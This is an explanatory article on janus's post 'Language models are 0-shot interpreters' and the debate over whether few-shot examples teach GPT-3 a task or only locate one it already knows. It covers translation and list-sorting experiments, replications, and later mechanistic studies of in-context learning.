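# janus's "Language models are 0-shot interpreters" and the idea that prompts locate tasks

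## GPT-3's few-shot results and the post that reinterpreted them

"Language models are 0-shot interpreters" is a blog post that janus, a pseudonymous writer, published on generative.ink in 2021. It concerns GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had presented a year earlier, and the practice of showing it a few solved examples of a task before giving it a new case. OpenAI's researchers had found that GPT-3's scores usually rose as they added examples, and many people concluded that the model learned the task from them. janus argued that for many tasks GPT-3 already had the ability from its training, and that the examples mainly showed which task the user wanted. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had made the same case that February in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*.

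### Base models and their prompts

A language model like GPT-3 takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 words. Training runs the model over a very large body of human writing and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody needs to label it. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. A model with only this training is called a *base model*, as GPT-3 was in 2020. Assistants such as ChatGPT start as base models and then get further training that gives them a stable, helpful character.

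*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages. About 93 per cent of the words in the training data were English and the rest were in other languages, so the model had already processed a good deal of foreign text before anyone asked it to translate.

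A base model has no separate channel for instructions. Someone who wants a translation has to write a text, the *prompt*, that a translation would naturally continue. The standard method before GPT-3 was fine-tuning, in which researchers retrain a model's weights on thousands of labelled examples or more for each new task. Brown and colleagues left the weights alone and varied the prompt. Their 0-shot prompts described the task in words and gave no solved example. The 1-shot prompts added a single example, and the few-shot prompts added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100, since GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. For a toy translation task, a 0-shot prompt might read:

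```
Translate French to English.
le fromage =
```

The 1-shot version puts one solved case before the open one:

```
Translate French to English.
le pain = bread
le fromage =
```

A few-shot version, here with three examples, continues in the same way:

```
Translate French to English.
le pain = bread
la pomme = apple
le couteau = knife
le fromage =
```

Each time, the user hopes the model will continue with "cheese". None of the examples contains the word *fromage*, so a model that gets it right must have learned the word in training. The examples do establish the form of the answer, a short English phrase with no article or comment.

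### What more examples did to the scores

The table shows some of GPT-3's results from Brown and colleagues. The translation row uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | 0-shot | 1-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating French into English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
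| Answering factual questions from memory (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winograd) | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Translation into English improved by 18 points, from well below the best systems that worked without paired training sentences to above them. The few-shot prompts for translation held 64 sentence pairs, a page or two of text. Examples made no clear difference on the Winograd questions, which GPT-3 already answered well, and even with examples it could not do the reversed-words task at all. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, down to 125 million weights, and found that the gap between 0-shot and few-shot scores often widened with model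 size. They took this as a possible sign that larger models are better at using the contents of a prompt.

In the LAMBADA row, one example made GPT-3's score worse, but many made it much better. The test asks for the final word of a passage, but a base model cannot tell that the passage must end there, so it also gives probability to words that could continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues therefore recast the examples as sentences with a blank to fill, so that the model could infer that exactly one word was wanted. They suggested that one example was too few to make the pattern recognisable. On this account, the examples improved the score by showing what counted as an answer, not by teaching GPT-3 how stories end. OpenAI's own paper thus contains a clear instance of the effect that janus later made central. Brown and colleagues also conceded that 0-shot tests can be "unfairly hard",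 since even a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash would not know what to put in the columns.

### Meta-learning, and a question left open

Brown and colleagues called the general phenomenon *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn, and described it as two loops. In the outer loop, training, the model develops a broad set of skills and an ability to recognize patterns. In the inner loop, which takes place within a single prompt, it uses those abilities to handle the task at hand. They called this inner loop *in-context learning*, a term that covers any improvement a model gets from the text of its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

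In the GPT-3 paper's definition, the model uses its skills "to rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task". Adapting to a task is different from recognising it, and the authors meant to cover both. They wrote in a footnote that their terms were to stay "agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch when it runs or recognises patterns from its training.

Brown and colleagues returned to this question in their limitations section, where they described a spectrum. At one end, the training text already contains demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model has seen the task in a different format, or has to adapt a general skill such as question answering to a particular style. At the far end is *task learning* in the strict sense, where the model learns from the prompt a rule linking inputs to outputs that it had not learned in training. They expected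 GPT-3's place on the spectrum to vary by task. Translation, they wrote, "clearly must be learned during pretraining". They thought unscrambling words and using invented ones were the tasks most likely to be learned from the prompt.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gives two reasons for thinking that GPT-3 learned to unscramble words from the examples in its prompt. GPT-3 could rarely do these tasks without examples, and the tasks are so artificial that the training data probably did not include them, though the authors could not confirm this. The second reason is stronger, because a low 0-shot score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the prompt is unclear. Even on the symbol-removal task, adding a plain-English description of what to do raised the scores, although the description contained no worked example.

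### How readers took the results

The paper's title left out most of these qualifications. In late May 2020, within days of publication, Nostalgebraist objected in *gpt 3 a disappointing paper* that Brown and colleagues showed little interest in whether the model learned progressively over the course of a prompt. On SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests, Nostalgebraist saw a jump from no examples to one and then "a pretty flat line", while Brown and colleagues described the same curve as a steady improvement. Nostalgebraist had at first missed a second graph, for the symbol-removal task, and found it more impressive, but still thought the paper gave little attention to learning within the prompt.

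Some readers drew the opposite lesson. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly with examples in its prompt, and one commenter under Nostalgebraist's post concluded that it had worked out what addition is from fifty examples. The commenter also called GPT-3 the first "proto-AGI", an early form of artificial general intelligence. Brown and colleagues were much more cautious. They wrote that the weaker 0-shot arithmetic scores suggested that adapting to the task, "or at the very least recognition of the task", was important.

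In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the same blogger, writing as nost (2021), later used translation to explain the puzzle. A hundred pairs of sentences cannot teach anyone French, so the model either already knows French or doesn't, yet the examples still help. The puzzle is what the model gets from them. nost thought the GPT-3 paper was careful about the mechanism in its footnotes but used wording that encouraged casual readers to think the model learns new tasks as it goes.

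### The paper and the post

Reynolds and McDonell released their paper as a preprint on 15 February 2021, and it appeared that May in the extended abstracts of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. janus has called it "my paper" and adapted its second half into a companion post on methods of writing prompts. "Language models are 0-shot interpreters" expands on the first half, which is about examples.

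Reynolds and McDonell argued that the main function of the examples in a GPT-3 prompt is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks", and that the model is often not learning the task from them. If that is right, any text that identifies the task clearly enough should work as well as examples. They reported that some 0-shot prompts matched or beat few-shot ones at translating French. janus's post adds an experiment on sorting lists of numbers.

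The post's title changes two terms in OpenAI's. "Few-shot" becomes "0-shot", since a prompt with no examples may be enough, and "learners" becomes "interpreters". In computing, an interpreter is a program that reads instructions and carries them out directly, which fits Reynolds and McDonell's description of prompt writing as "programming in natural language". The everyday sense of someone who translates also fits, because translation was their test case.

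Reynolds and McDonell used two terms differently from Brown and colleagues. Brown and colleagues used "zero-shot" for a prompt containing only a verbal instruction. Reynolds and McDonell applied it to any prompt without a solved example, including a translation prompt that names the two languages but never mentions translating. They also contrasted task location with meta-learning, which Brown and colleagues had defined broadly enough to include recognizing a familiar task. In the dispute that followed, "meta-learning" means the narrower claim that GPT-3 learned how to learn during training and then learns the new task from the examples when it runs.

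janus was therefore taking a side on a question that the GPT-3 authors had themselves raised. According to nost, who quotes the post at some length, janus reproduced the footnote about agnosticism, observed that the later discussion added little to it, and set out to investigate the uncertainty. janus also wanted to change the vocabulary, so that in some settings researchers would ask how a prompt communicates a task before they ask what the model has learned from it. The compiler of a printed collection of janus's essays gives a similar account in *Preface to "Simulacra and Simulation"*. There janus accepts few-shot prompts as a legitimate tool, and traces their prominence in OpenAI's papers to the habits of supervised learning, the older branch of the field in which a model really does learn from solved cases.

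A score on a prompted test depends on both whether the model can do the task and whether the prompt makes the task clear. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that OpenAI's 0-shot figures had significantly underestimated GPT-3. According to nost, larger models are better both at tasks and at guessing what a prompt's writer wants, so part of their apparent gain in ability may come from better guesses about the prompt.

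WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent with examples, no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings without success and listed comparing sentences among the model's weaknesses. Yet a commenter under Nostalgebraist's post reported that Matt Brockman, who experimented with GPT-3 prompts, had closed half the gap to fine-tuned models by rewriting only the prompt. The report is second-hand, but it suggests that a prompt's wording can keep even a few-shot score well below what the model can do.

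The two papers disagreed less than their titles suggest. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that GPT-3 is "often" not learning from its examples, which allows for tasks where it is. They demonstrated their claim on translation, an ability that Brown and colleagues had already attributed to training. On that task, the two papers disagreed about what the examples contribute and how well GPT-3 does without them. Reynolds and McDonell did not test the scrambled-word tasks, where Brown and colleagues thought they saw real learning.

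## The argument for task location and its two experiments

Reynolds and McDonell's case for task location rests on comparing prompts that contain solved examples with prompts that contain none. The argument has four steps:

1. A few examples carry too little information to teach a task such as translation.
2. If the examples did teach GPT-3 the task, a prompt without them should give worse results.
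3. Some prompts without examples give results that are as good or better.
4. So in these cases the examples mainly identify a task that GPT-3 had already learned.

Ten pairs of news sentences might contain 250 French words, many of them repeats of *le* and *de*. Reynolds and McDonell agreed with Brown and colleagues that GPT-3's knowledge of French came mostly from its training, so both groups accepted the first step of the argument. That step is weaker for simpler tasks. A person can see from ten sorted lists that the numbers should run from smallest to largest, and GPT-3 might in principle learn so short a rule from its prompt.

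The claim that a prompt without examples should do worse than one with examples holds only if both prompts are equally clear. A prompt with ten examples in a confusing layout might teach GPT-3 a little and still do worse than a very clear prompt with no examples. A fairer test keeps the wording fixed and changes only the number of examples, and the translation experiment includes such a comparison.

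If GPT-3 translates well from a prompt with no examples, that proves it did not need examples to learn how to translate. It might still learn something from examples when a prompt has them, such as a house style or the usual translation of a technical term. A high 0-shot score therefore doesn't prove that examples *mainly* identify the task, but this is the most likely explanation. The inference is strong for translation, because ten sentence pairs can teach the model very little beyond which task to do.

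### The translation experiment

Reynolds and McDonell tested French-to-English translation on WMT'14, a standard set of news sentences with human reference translations, and scored the output with BLEU. They used Babbage and Curie, two smaller variants of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through its API. They first tried to reproduce OpenAI's results with prompts in OpenAI's style, then wrote two prompts of their own.

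The "simple colon" prompt gives the names of the two languages and the sentence to translate:

```
French: Le chat dort sur la chaise.
English:
```

In the versions with examples, solved pairs in the same layout come first. The "master translator" prompt sets a small scene:

```
A French phrase is provided: Le chat dort sur la chaise.
The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:
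```

A text laid out like the simple colon prompt would normally continue with the same sentence in English, even though the prompt never mentions translation. Reynolds and McDonell call this kind of cue a *signifier*, a pattern that calls up a task the model already knows, without explaining how to do it. They point out that a signifier can be very compact, since the phrase "translate French to English" covers every possible French sentence, while a list of examples covers only the sentences in it.

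These are the BLEU scores they obtained:

| Model and prompt | 0-shot | 1-shot | 10-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage, OpenAI style | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| Babbage, simple colon | 23.5 | 18.0 | 24.1 |
| Babbage, master translator | 26.5 | – | – |
| Curie, OpenAI style | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Curie, simple colon | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Curie, master translator | 32.9 | – | – |

The simple colon prompt without examples beat the OpenAI-style prompt with ten examples by more than five points on Curie, but lost to it by 1.6 points on Babbage. Reynolds and McDonell do not mention this exception when they call the simple prompt better. The master translator prompt beat the ten-example OpenAI-style prompt on both models, though by only 1.4 points on Babbage.

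The scores within each format are more informative because only the number of examples changes. Ten examples added 9.2 points on both models in OpenAI's format, but only 0.6 points on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie in the simple colon format. If the examples were teaching the models French, they should have helped by similar amounts in both formats. Instead, they helped mainly where the 0-shot prompt was poor, as task location predicts.

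### Failures to attempt the task

nost quotes janus's description of what went wrong with the weak 0-shot prompts. Often GPT-3 did not attempt a translation at all. It produced a line break, repeated the French sentence or wrote a different French one. BLEU gives such an output a score near zero. A middling score over the whole test set could therefore mean that the model translated everything badly, or that it translated some sentences well and never attempted the others.

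janus suspected that examples made GPT-3 attempt the translation more often without making its attempts any better. janus then ran an experiment on this, and according to nost the results seemed to confirm it. janus thought the same was probably true of most of OpenAI's translation results, but said that it would take much more testing to know.

Such failures make sense for a base model, which continues a text in any way that fits. Given the instruction "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, it might continue the French passage. Reynolds and McDonell therefore advise writing prompts that fit the wanted continuation but not the unwanted ones. Adding the label "English:" makes another French sentence unlikely. A series of translated pairs has the same effect, since a text that has alternated between French and English ten times will probably do so again.

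BLOOM, an open model that covers 46 languages, had similar problems. Bawden and Yvon (2023), in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, found that its 0-shot translations suffered because it kept writing past the end of the translation or wrote in the wrong language. Adding examples greatly improved its results. Writing past the end is a formatting mistake, which a model can make even if it handles both languages well. Writing in the wrong language is more ambiguous, since it might also result from weakness in the right one.

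### Why one example made the scores worse

In the simple colon format, a single example lowered the score by 5.5 points on Babbage and 5.7 on Curie. Reynolds and McDonell examined the outputs and attributed the drop to what they call *semantic contamination*, in which GPT-3 treated the meaning of the example as relevant to the new sentence, as if both were part of one continuous story. If the example were about a fire in Lyon and the next sentence about a minister's speech, details of the fire might turn up in the translation of the speech.

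With ten unrelated examples it is much clearer that each pair stands alone, and the scores recovered. Reynolds and McDonell saw the same effect on other tasks when a prompt had only a few examples. They suggested adding context to establish that the examples are separate. The effect can also be useful, and they credited it for earlier researchers' success in improving GPT-3's performance by choosing suitable examples for each task.

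In OpenAI's format, by contrast, one example raised the score by more than five points on both models. This is probably because a single example clarifies the task but also brings in irrelevant content. The OpenAI-style prompt was unclear enough that the added clarity outweighed the interference, while the simple colon prompt was already clear, so the example mostly hurt.

The drop is hard to explain if the model learns more French from each example. But it does not rule out learning, because a learner can easily draw the wrong rule from a single example.

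### What the translation scores leave open

OpenAI had reported better few-shot scores than any that Reynolds and McDonell obtained. With 64 examples, its models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights scored 36.4 and 38.3. Reynolds and McDonell's best 0-shot scores were 26.5 on Babbage and 33.3 on Curie, the models they matched to those sizes. Limits on the API kept them from running 64 examples, so they used ten, and the few-shot baseline that their 0-shot prompts beat was weaker than OpenAI's.

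The baseline was also weak because the reproduction scored lower with ten examples than the 31.6 and 31.4 that OpenAI had reported with one. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that OpenAI might have changed its API since publishing, or used settings it did not report. They also had to infer the sizes of Babbage and Curie, which OpenAI had not disclosed. If the two models were smaller than they assumed, OpenAI's figures came from more capable models, and the comparison is unfair to the 0-shot prompts.

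The five-point gap between Curie's best 0-shot score and OpenAI's 64-shot score could therefore come from the extra examples, a difference between the models, or unreported settings. The experiment cannot separate these causes, so it does not rule out that a large number of examples does more than identify the task.

Reynolds and McDonell tested only one language pair, citing limited money and time. They also wrote that simple formatting changes improved most of the worst 0-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper, especially those for answering questions. This would make the finding much more general, but they published scores only for French.

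The experiment is also relevant to OpenAI's observation that larger models gain more from examples. According to nost, janus compared ordinary 0-shot prompts with a control prompt that gave no information about the task. In larger models, switching from the control to the 0-shot prompt accounted for more of the few-shot performance, and adding examples accounted for less. The translation scores fit this. Moving from Babbage to the larger Curie raised the simple colon 0-shot score by 9.8 points and the OpenAI-style 10-shot score by only 2.8.

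### Sorting lists with a Python prompt

Sorting is a useful second test because it requires very little knowledge. Ten solved lists contain enough information to work out what sorting is, whereas nobody could learn French from ten sentence pairs. If GPT-3 can learn any task from examples, it might learn this one.

janus asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five integers. With a plain description of the task and no examples, it got 28 per cent of the lists right, and with ten examples it got 50 per cent. With a prompt that had no examples but looked like documentation for the programming language Python, it got 76 per cent.

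Python has a built-in command, `list.sort()`, that puts a list in order, and programming tutorials often show a list before and after someone runs it. janus's prompt imitated such a tutorial. Aivean (2021), in *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task*, used a prompt in the same style on Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. It opens with a short explanation of the command, including the fact that the smallest number will come first, and ends like this:

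```
list = [83, 12, 47, 5, 61]
list.sort() =>
```

The model continues the text without running Python, and the most likely continuation of a tutorial at this point is the sorted list. This gives the word "interpreter" in janus's title a fairly literal sense. GPT-3 predicts what a Python interpreter would print after running `list.sort()`, so its output matches the interpreter's whenever the prediction is right.

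janus argued that meta-learning, in the sense of learning the task from the examples, cannot explain these results. The Python prompt gave GPT-3 no extra information about how to sort, and yet it worked much better than ten solved lists. Whatever let GPT-3 sort three lists in four must have come from its training.

The argument is sound for the 76 per cent score but less conclusive about the rise from 28 to 50 per cent that came with the ten examples. The examples may only have made the task clearer, but GPT-3 may also have learned something about sorting from them. The Python result does not rule this out, though it does show that the few-shot score was well short of what GPT-3 could already do.

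### Is there a single sorting skill?

The phrase "task location" suggests that GPT-3 has one stored ability to sort and that a prompt either locates it or does not. The three scores do not show whether this is true, because a model that sorts half the lists correctly might be using a good method half the time or a poor method all the time. For translation, janus could tell from the blank and French outputs that GPT-3 had often not attempted the task. A wrongly sorted list is harder to interpret because it may be a genuine attempt. janus asked whether the weaker prompts produced a different, inferior strategy or a corrupted version of the same one, but did not know.

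In reply to janus, nost suspected that GPT-3 had no general sorting procedure and instead had heavily compressed memories of many programming tutorials, each showing a short list before and after sorting. Averaging over these memories, with some help from simple operations such as comparing two small numbers, would usually put a short list in order. But GPT-3 would not have learned that a list can be any length or can hold things other than numbers. nost's evidence was that GPT-3's sorting depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, whereas it handles English syntax well in almost any context.

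This would explain why a prompt that resembled a tutorial worked best. It is compatible with the main claim of task location, because the memories come from training, not from the prompt. janus and nost agreed that GPT-3 did not behave as if it had a central store of skills available in every context. But janus thought it had learned the underlying pattern of sorting and often failed to use it, while nost thought it was imitating many separate instances. On nost's view, a good prompt mainly triggers the relevant memories rather than locating a sorting skill.

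### Roger's replication

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, later repeated the sorting test on davinci-002, a newer base model from OpenAI. The model sorted five-item lists almost perfectly with any prompt, so Roger used lists of ten.

| Prompt | janus: GPT-3, five items | Roger: davinci-002, ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description, 0-shot | 28% | about 60% |
| Python style, 0-shot | 76% | about 60% |
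| With examples | 50% (10 examples) | about 25% (32 examples) |

Roger concluded that janus's finding mostly did not replicate, because the Python styling made no difference. With 200 lists, a score near 60 per cent is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but not one close to the 48 points that janus had found.

Roger's result on the effect of examples, however, is more extreme than janus's. Ten examples did better than a plain description in janus's test, while 32 examples did far worse than one in Roger's. One possible cause is semantic contamination, in which numbers from the earlier lists appear in the answer, but the scores alone cannot confirm it. In both tests the best 0-shot prompt clearly beat the prompt with examples, which is the result the argument for task location relies on.

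Roger also tried Mistral's base model Mixtral 8x7B and found no meaningful difference between the three kinds of prompt at any list length, though more examples may have helped slightly. Mixtral made no mistakes until the lists reached about 40 items, and Roger suggested that models above a certain size may do such tasks well without special prompting. The result counts somewhat against extending nost's account to later models. Tutorials seldom print lists of 40 numbers, so a model that can sort them has probably learned something more general than remembered examples.

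Accounts differ on where janus published the sorting experiment. The preface to the printed collection of janus's essays places the Python prompts in "Language models are 0-shot interpreters", but Roger cites "List sorting does not play well with few-shot", which the collection's table of contents lists as a separate piece. The second essay is probably the main source because its title closely matches the result, though janus may have described the experiment in both.

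*SortBench* (2025), a later benchmark that tests language models on sorting, gives them no examples, only a short instruction to sort a list the way Python would. The paper acknowledges that examples or a more careful prompt might raise the scores, but argues that a model should not need them for such a basic skill.

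## Whether examples locate a task or teach it

The translation and sorting scores show that a well-chosen prompt can match or beat ten examples, but they don't show what examples do when a prompt includes them. To find out, we need a definition of task location whose predictions differ from those of learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues supplied one in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), nine months after Reynolds and McDonell's paper.

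### An average over possible tasks

Most documents keep to one subject and form. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. To predict such a text well, a model has to infer from the opening what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a *concept*. A prompt that gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and breaks off after "Marie Curie was" resembles a biography enough for the model to infer the same concept and answer "Polish".

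If each concept is a task, the model's answer is an average over the tasks it might be doing:

```
P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of  P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)
```

Here P(task | prompt) is the probability of each task given the prompt, and P(answer | task, prompt) is the probability of the answer given both the task and the prompt. A prompt locates a task by raising P(task | prompt). To teach, it has to improve P(answer | task, prompt) or add a task that was not already among the possible tasks.

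An invented case shows the difference. Suppose a prompt ends with a French sentence, which the model might "translate" (probability 0.3) or "continue in French" (0.7). Each solved example is ten times more likely under "translate" than under "continue in French". The odds of translating start at 3 to 7 and rise to 30 to 7 after one example and 300 to 7 after two. Suppose also that the model gets nine sentences in ten right when it translates, and none when it continues in French.

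| Solved examples | Probability of "translate" | Probability of a correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The score more than triples, although the model translates no better. A well-worded prompt can do the same without examples. A heading that is ten times more likely under "translate" has the same effect as one example, and a heading that is a hundred times more likely has the same effect as two. But a probability of zero stays zero however much it is multiplied, so if a model comes to perform a task to which its training gave no weight, it must have learned the task from the prompt.

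Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the right concept comes to outweigh the wrong ones as examples accumulate. After *n* examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is proportional to exp(*n* × *r*), where *r* is the average logarithm of the ratio between an example's probability under the wrong concept and its probability under the right one. In the invented case, *r* is log(1/10), or about −2.3. If *r* stays below zero, the wrong concept's relative weight approaches zero as *n* grows.

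However, a prompt doesn't read like ordinary text, since no biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof works only if each example carries more information about the concept than these unnatural joins obscure, and longer examples make that easier. Some of this information is in the questions themselves, regardless of which answers they are paired with.

The researchers then trained small models on an artificial language with five concepts, each with its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none and recovered with more, much as it had with the simple colon prompt. Xie and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar layout of the prompt was a distraction at first. In-context learning failed when they wrote prompts from concepts not in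 the training data.

Task location predicts that failure, but the result is weak evidence about GPT-3, because training a model on only five concepts does little to make it good at learning a sixth. The proof can't settle whether examples locate a task or teach it either, because it assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in training.

Large models also may not follow Bayes' rule at all. A Bayesian system's forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction as it sees more data of the same kind. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study from the same year that found that language models violate this requirement. The formula may therefore describe real models only roughly, but its distinction between choosing a task and doing it well does not depend on exact Bayesian updating.

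### Roish, and what janus conceded

janus's own example of a task that calls for demonstration is an invented language named Roish. A prompt of this kind might read:

```
English: The last train leaves at nine.
Roish: Thero lastro trainro leavesro atro ninero.
English: We missed dinner.
Roish:
```

The answer is "Wero missedro dinnerro." GPT-3's training data is very unlikely to have contained Roish, so the ending "ro" has to come from the prompt. But regular word endings and games like Pig Latin are common in human languages. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might cope with some unseen concepts if it had learned general operations such as copying and reordering. On that view, a Roish prompt locates the operation of adding an ending and teaches the model which ending to add. Whether this counts as location or learning depends partly on how finely one divides up tasks.

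janus accepted that such learning happens. In the exchange with nost, janus wrote that GPT-3 is capable of meta-learning, but that this way of seeing it is often misleading, especially for translation. janus thought that continuing almost any long text requires something similar. The early pages of a story establish facts and personalities that the later pages must respect, and few-shot prompting is a special case of this.

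janus recommended giving examples when the answer needs an unusual format, or when a task is easier to show than to describe. janus replied "Certainly not!" to readers who had concluded from the paper that janus thought 0-shot prompts were always better.

### A prediction about failed attempts

Reynolds and McDonell proposed a test that could separate the two readings. Many of GPT-3's worst 0-shot outputs were not translations at all. If examples only locate the task, removing those outputs from the scores should bring the 0-shot and 64-shot results close together, and perhaps make them equal. In the invented case, counting only the attempted translations gives 90 per cent in every row. If the examples also taught translation, the rows with more examples would still score higher. Reynolds and McDonell expected 1-shot prompts to remain clearly worse than 0-shot and 64-shot prompts, because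 of contamination from the single example.

They did not run this test, though janus's later check on how often GPT-3 attempted a translation is relevant. Anyone running it would have to watch for a bias, because a model given a vague prompt may attempt mainly the easy sentences, which would make the remaining 0-shot outputs look better than they should.

Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023) provide indirect evidence in *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*. They worked mainly with text-davinci-002, a later GPT-3 model that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. They gave the model up to eight example translations and damaged these in different ways. Jumbling the words of the English sentences barely affected the quality of its German translations, but jumbling the German sentences made the quality worse than with no examples. A newer model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct,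 scored 34.2 for quality with intact examples, 35.2 with jumbled English and 25.5 with jumbled German.

So the model seems to have used the examples mainly as a guide to the form of its output. The pairing of sentences also had some effect, since translation quality fell when Raunak and colleagues matched English sentences with the wrong German ones, and it fell further with more examples.

They then tried to supply the missing signal without solved examples by having the model first generate text in the target language. The table gives BLEU and COMET-QE scores. COMET-QE uses a neural network to estimate translation quality without a reference translation. For COMET-QE, the researchers blanked any output in the source language so that copying would not earn a high score.

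| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | German, COMET-QE | German, BLEU | Russian, COMET-QE | Russian, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-shot | 32.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 | 19.8 |
| 0-shot with generated text | 37.7 | 23.1 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| 1-shot | 39.9 | 22.4 | 37.9 | 20.5 |
| 4-shot | 40.4 | 24.0 | 39.3 | 20.2 |

On COMET-QE, the generated text closed two thirds of the gap between no examples and four for German, and more than closed it for Russian, partly because fewer outputs were in the wrong language. That drop fits the prediction about failed attempts, but it is weaker evidence than a direct test, because Raunak and colleagues did not compare the prompts on attempted translations alone. BLEU also barely changed. A single example did not do the expected harm, since 1-shot prompts beat plain 0-shot ones on COMET-QE in both languages.

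### Random labels and substituted words

Classification tasks allow a cleaner experiment. The model picks one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, so a researcher can randomise the labels on the examples without changing anything else in the prompt. Min and colleagues (2022) did this, and according to Raunak and colleagues' summary, models still did better than with no examples. The examples still showed which labels were available and what sort of text to expect, and the ability to match texts to labels came from training.

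Yoo and colleagues (2022) replied that labels do matter when they are systematically wrong. The two findings are compatible. A model can rely on its training when labels are random, because they contain no rule, but reversed labels follow a consistent rule that contradicts its training.

Pan and colleagues (2023) named the two effects. *Task recognition* means identifying the set of possible labels, and *task learning* means working out from the examples which texts get which label. To isolate task learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as numbers or letters, which the model could not have learned to link to the reviews during training.

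Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, pointed out a weakness in this design. The reviews are still in ordinary English, so a model can recognise the task from them and only has to learn which symbol means "positive". Fang and colleagues instead replaced a large share of the reviews' vocabulary according to a fixed code, so that "school" might become "apple" wherever it occurred. In the control version, they chose a random replacement each time one of those words occurred, which left no code to learn. Any better performance with the fixed code than in the control must therefore come from something the model learned from the prompt.

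With 20 examples, the fixed code raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model with 8 billion weights, from 64.7 to 72.3 per cent on Amazon reviews. Across four models of similar size and four datasets, the fixed code did better in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 9.5 points. Its advantage with Llama on Amazon reviews grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with fifty.

These gains are good evidence of learning, but the model could have made them without decoding the text. Fang and colleagues chose examples that contained the test review's substituted words. The model could have learned that reviews containing "apple" tended to be positive without connecting "apple" to "school". When the researchers looked inside the models, they found only weak signs of decoding.

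### How a model represents a demonstrated task

Other researchers have studied what examples change inside a model, focusing on *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In 2023, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues independently found that the output of certain heads can represent a whole demonstrated task. They extracted a *function vector*, a single list of numbers, from prompts with examples. When they added it to the model's calculations on a prompt with no examples, the model still did the task. Something this compact looks more like a pointer to an ability than the ability itself, which fits the idea that examples locate a task.

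*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the heads that produce function vectors with *induction heads*, which many researchers had thought were the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. To identify function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave models prompts with shuffled answers, set each head in turn to its usual output for the task, and checked which ones made the right answer more likely.

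Yin and Steinhardt then disabled each type of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads badly hurt accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads hurt accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, as long as the heads that were also function-vector heads were left on. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, which led Yin and Steinhardt to suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model acquire the better function-vector mechanism.

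Few-shot prompts therefore seem to work largely through a summary of the task, and only slightly through direct copying. But a model might also build such a summary for a rule that wasn't in its training data. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that help models apply relations shown in the prompt, and the outputs of these heads also resemble function vectors. Finding a function vector therefore can't show whether the model had learned the task before it was given the prompt.

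In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head Analysis*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for Pan's two components in six models with 3 to 34 billion weights. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a direction in space, and each possible label has its own direction. An attention head's recognition score measures how much of its output lies in the space that the label directions span. Its learning score measures how strongly that part of the output favours the correct label over the others. The heads that scored highest on recognition were mostly different from those that scored highest on learning.

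Yang and colleagues traced weak 0-shot performance to an internal state that is poorly aligned with the possible labels. The output of recognition heads corrects this misalignment. This finding is probably the closest yet to a mechanical account of what janus described, in which a model has an ability but the prompt fails to direct the model to it.

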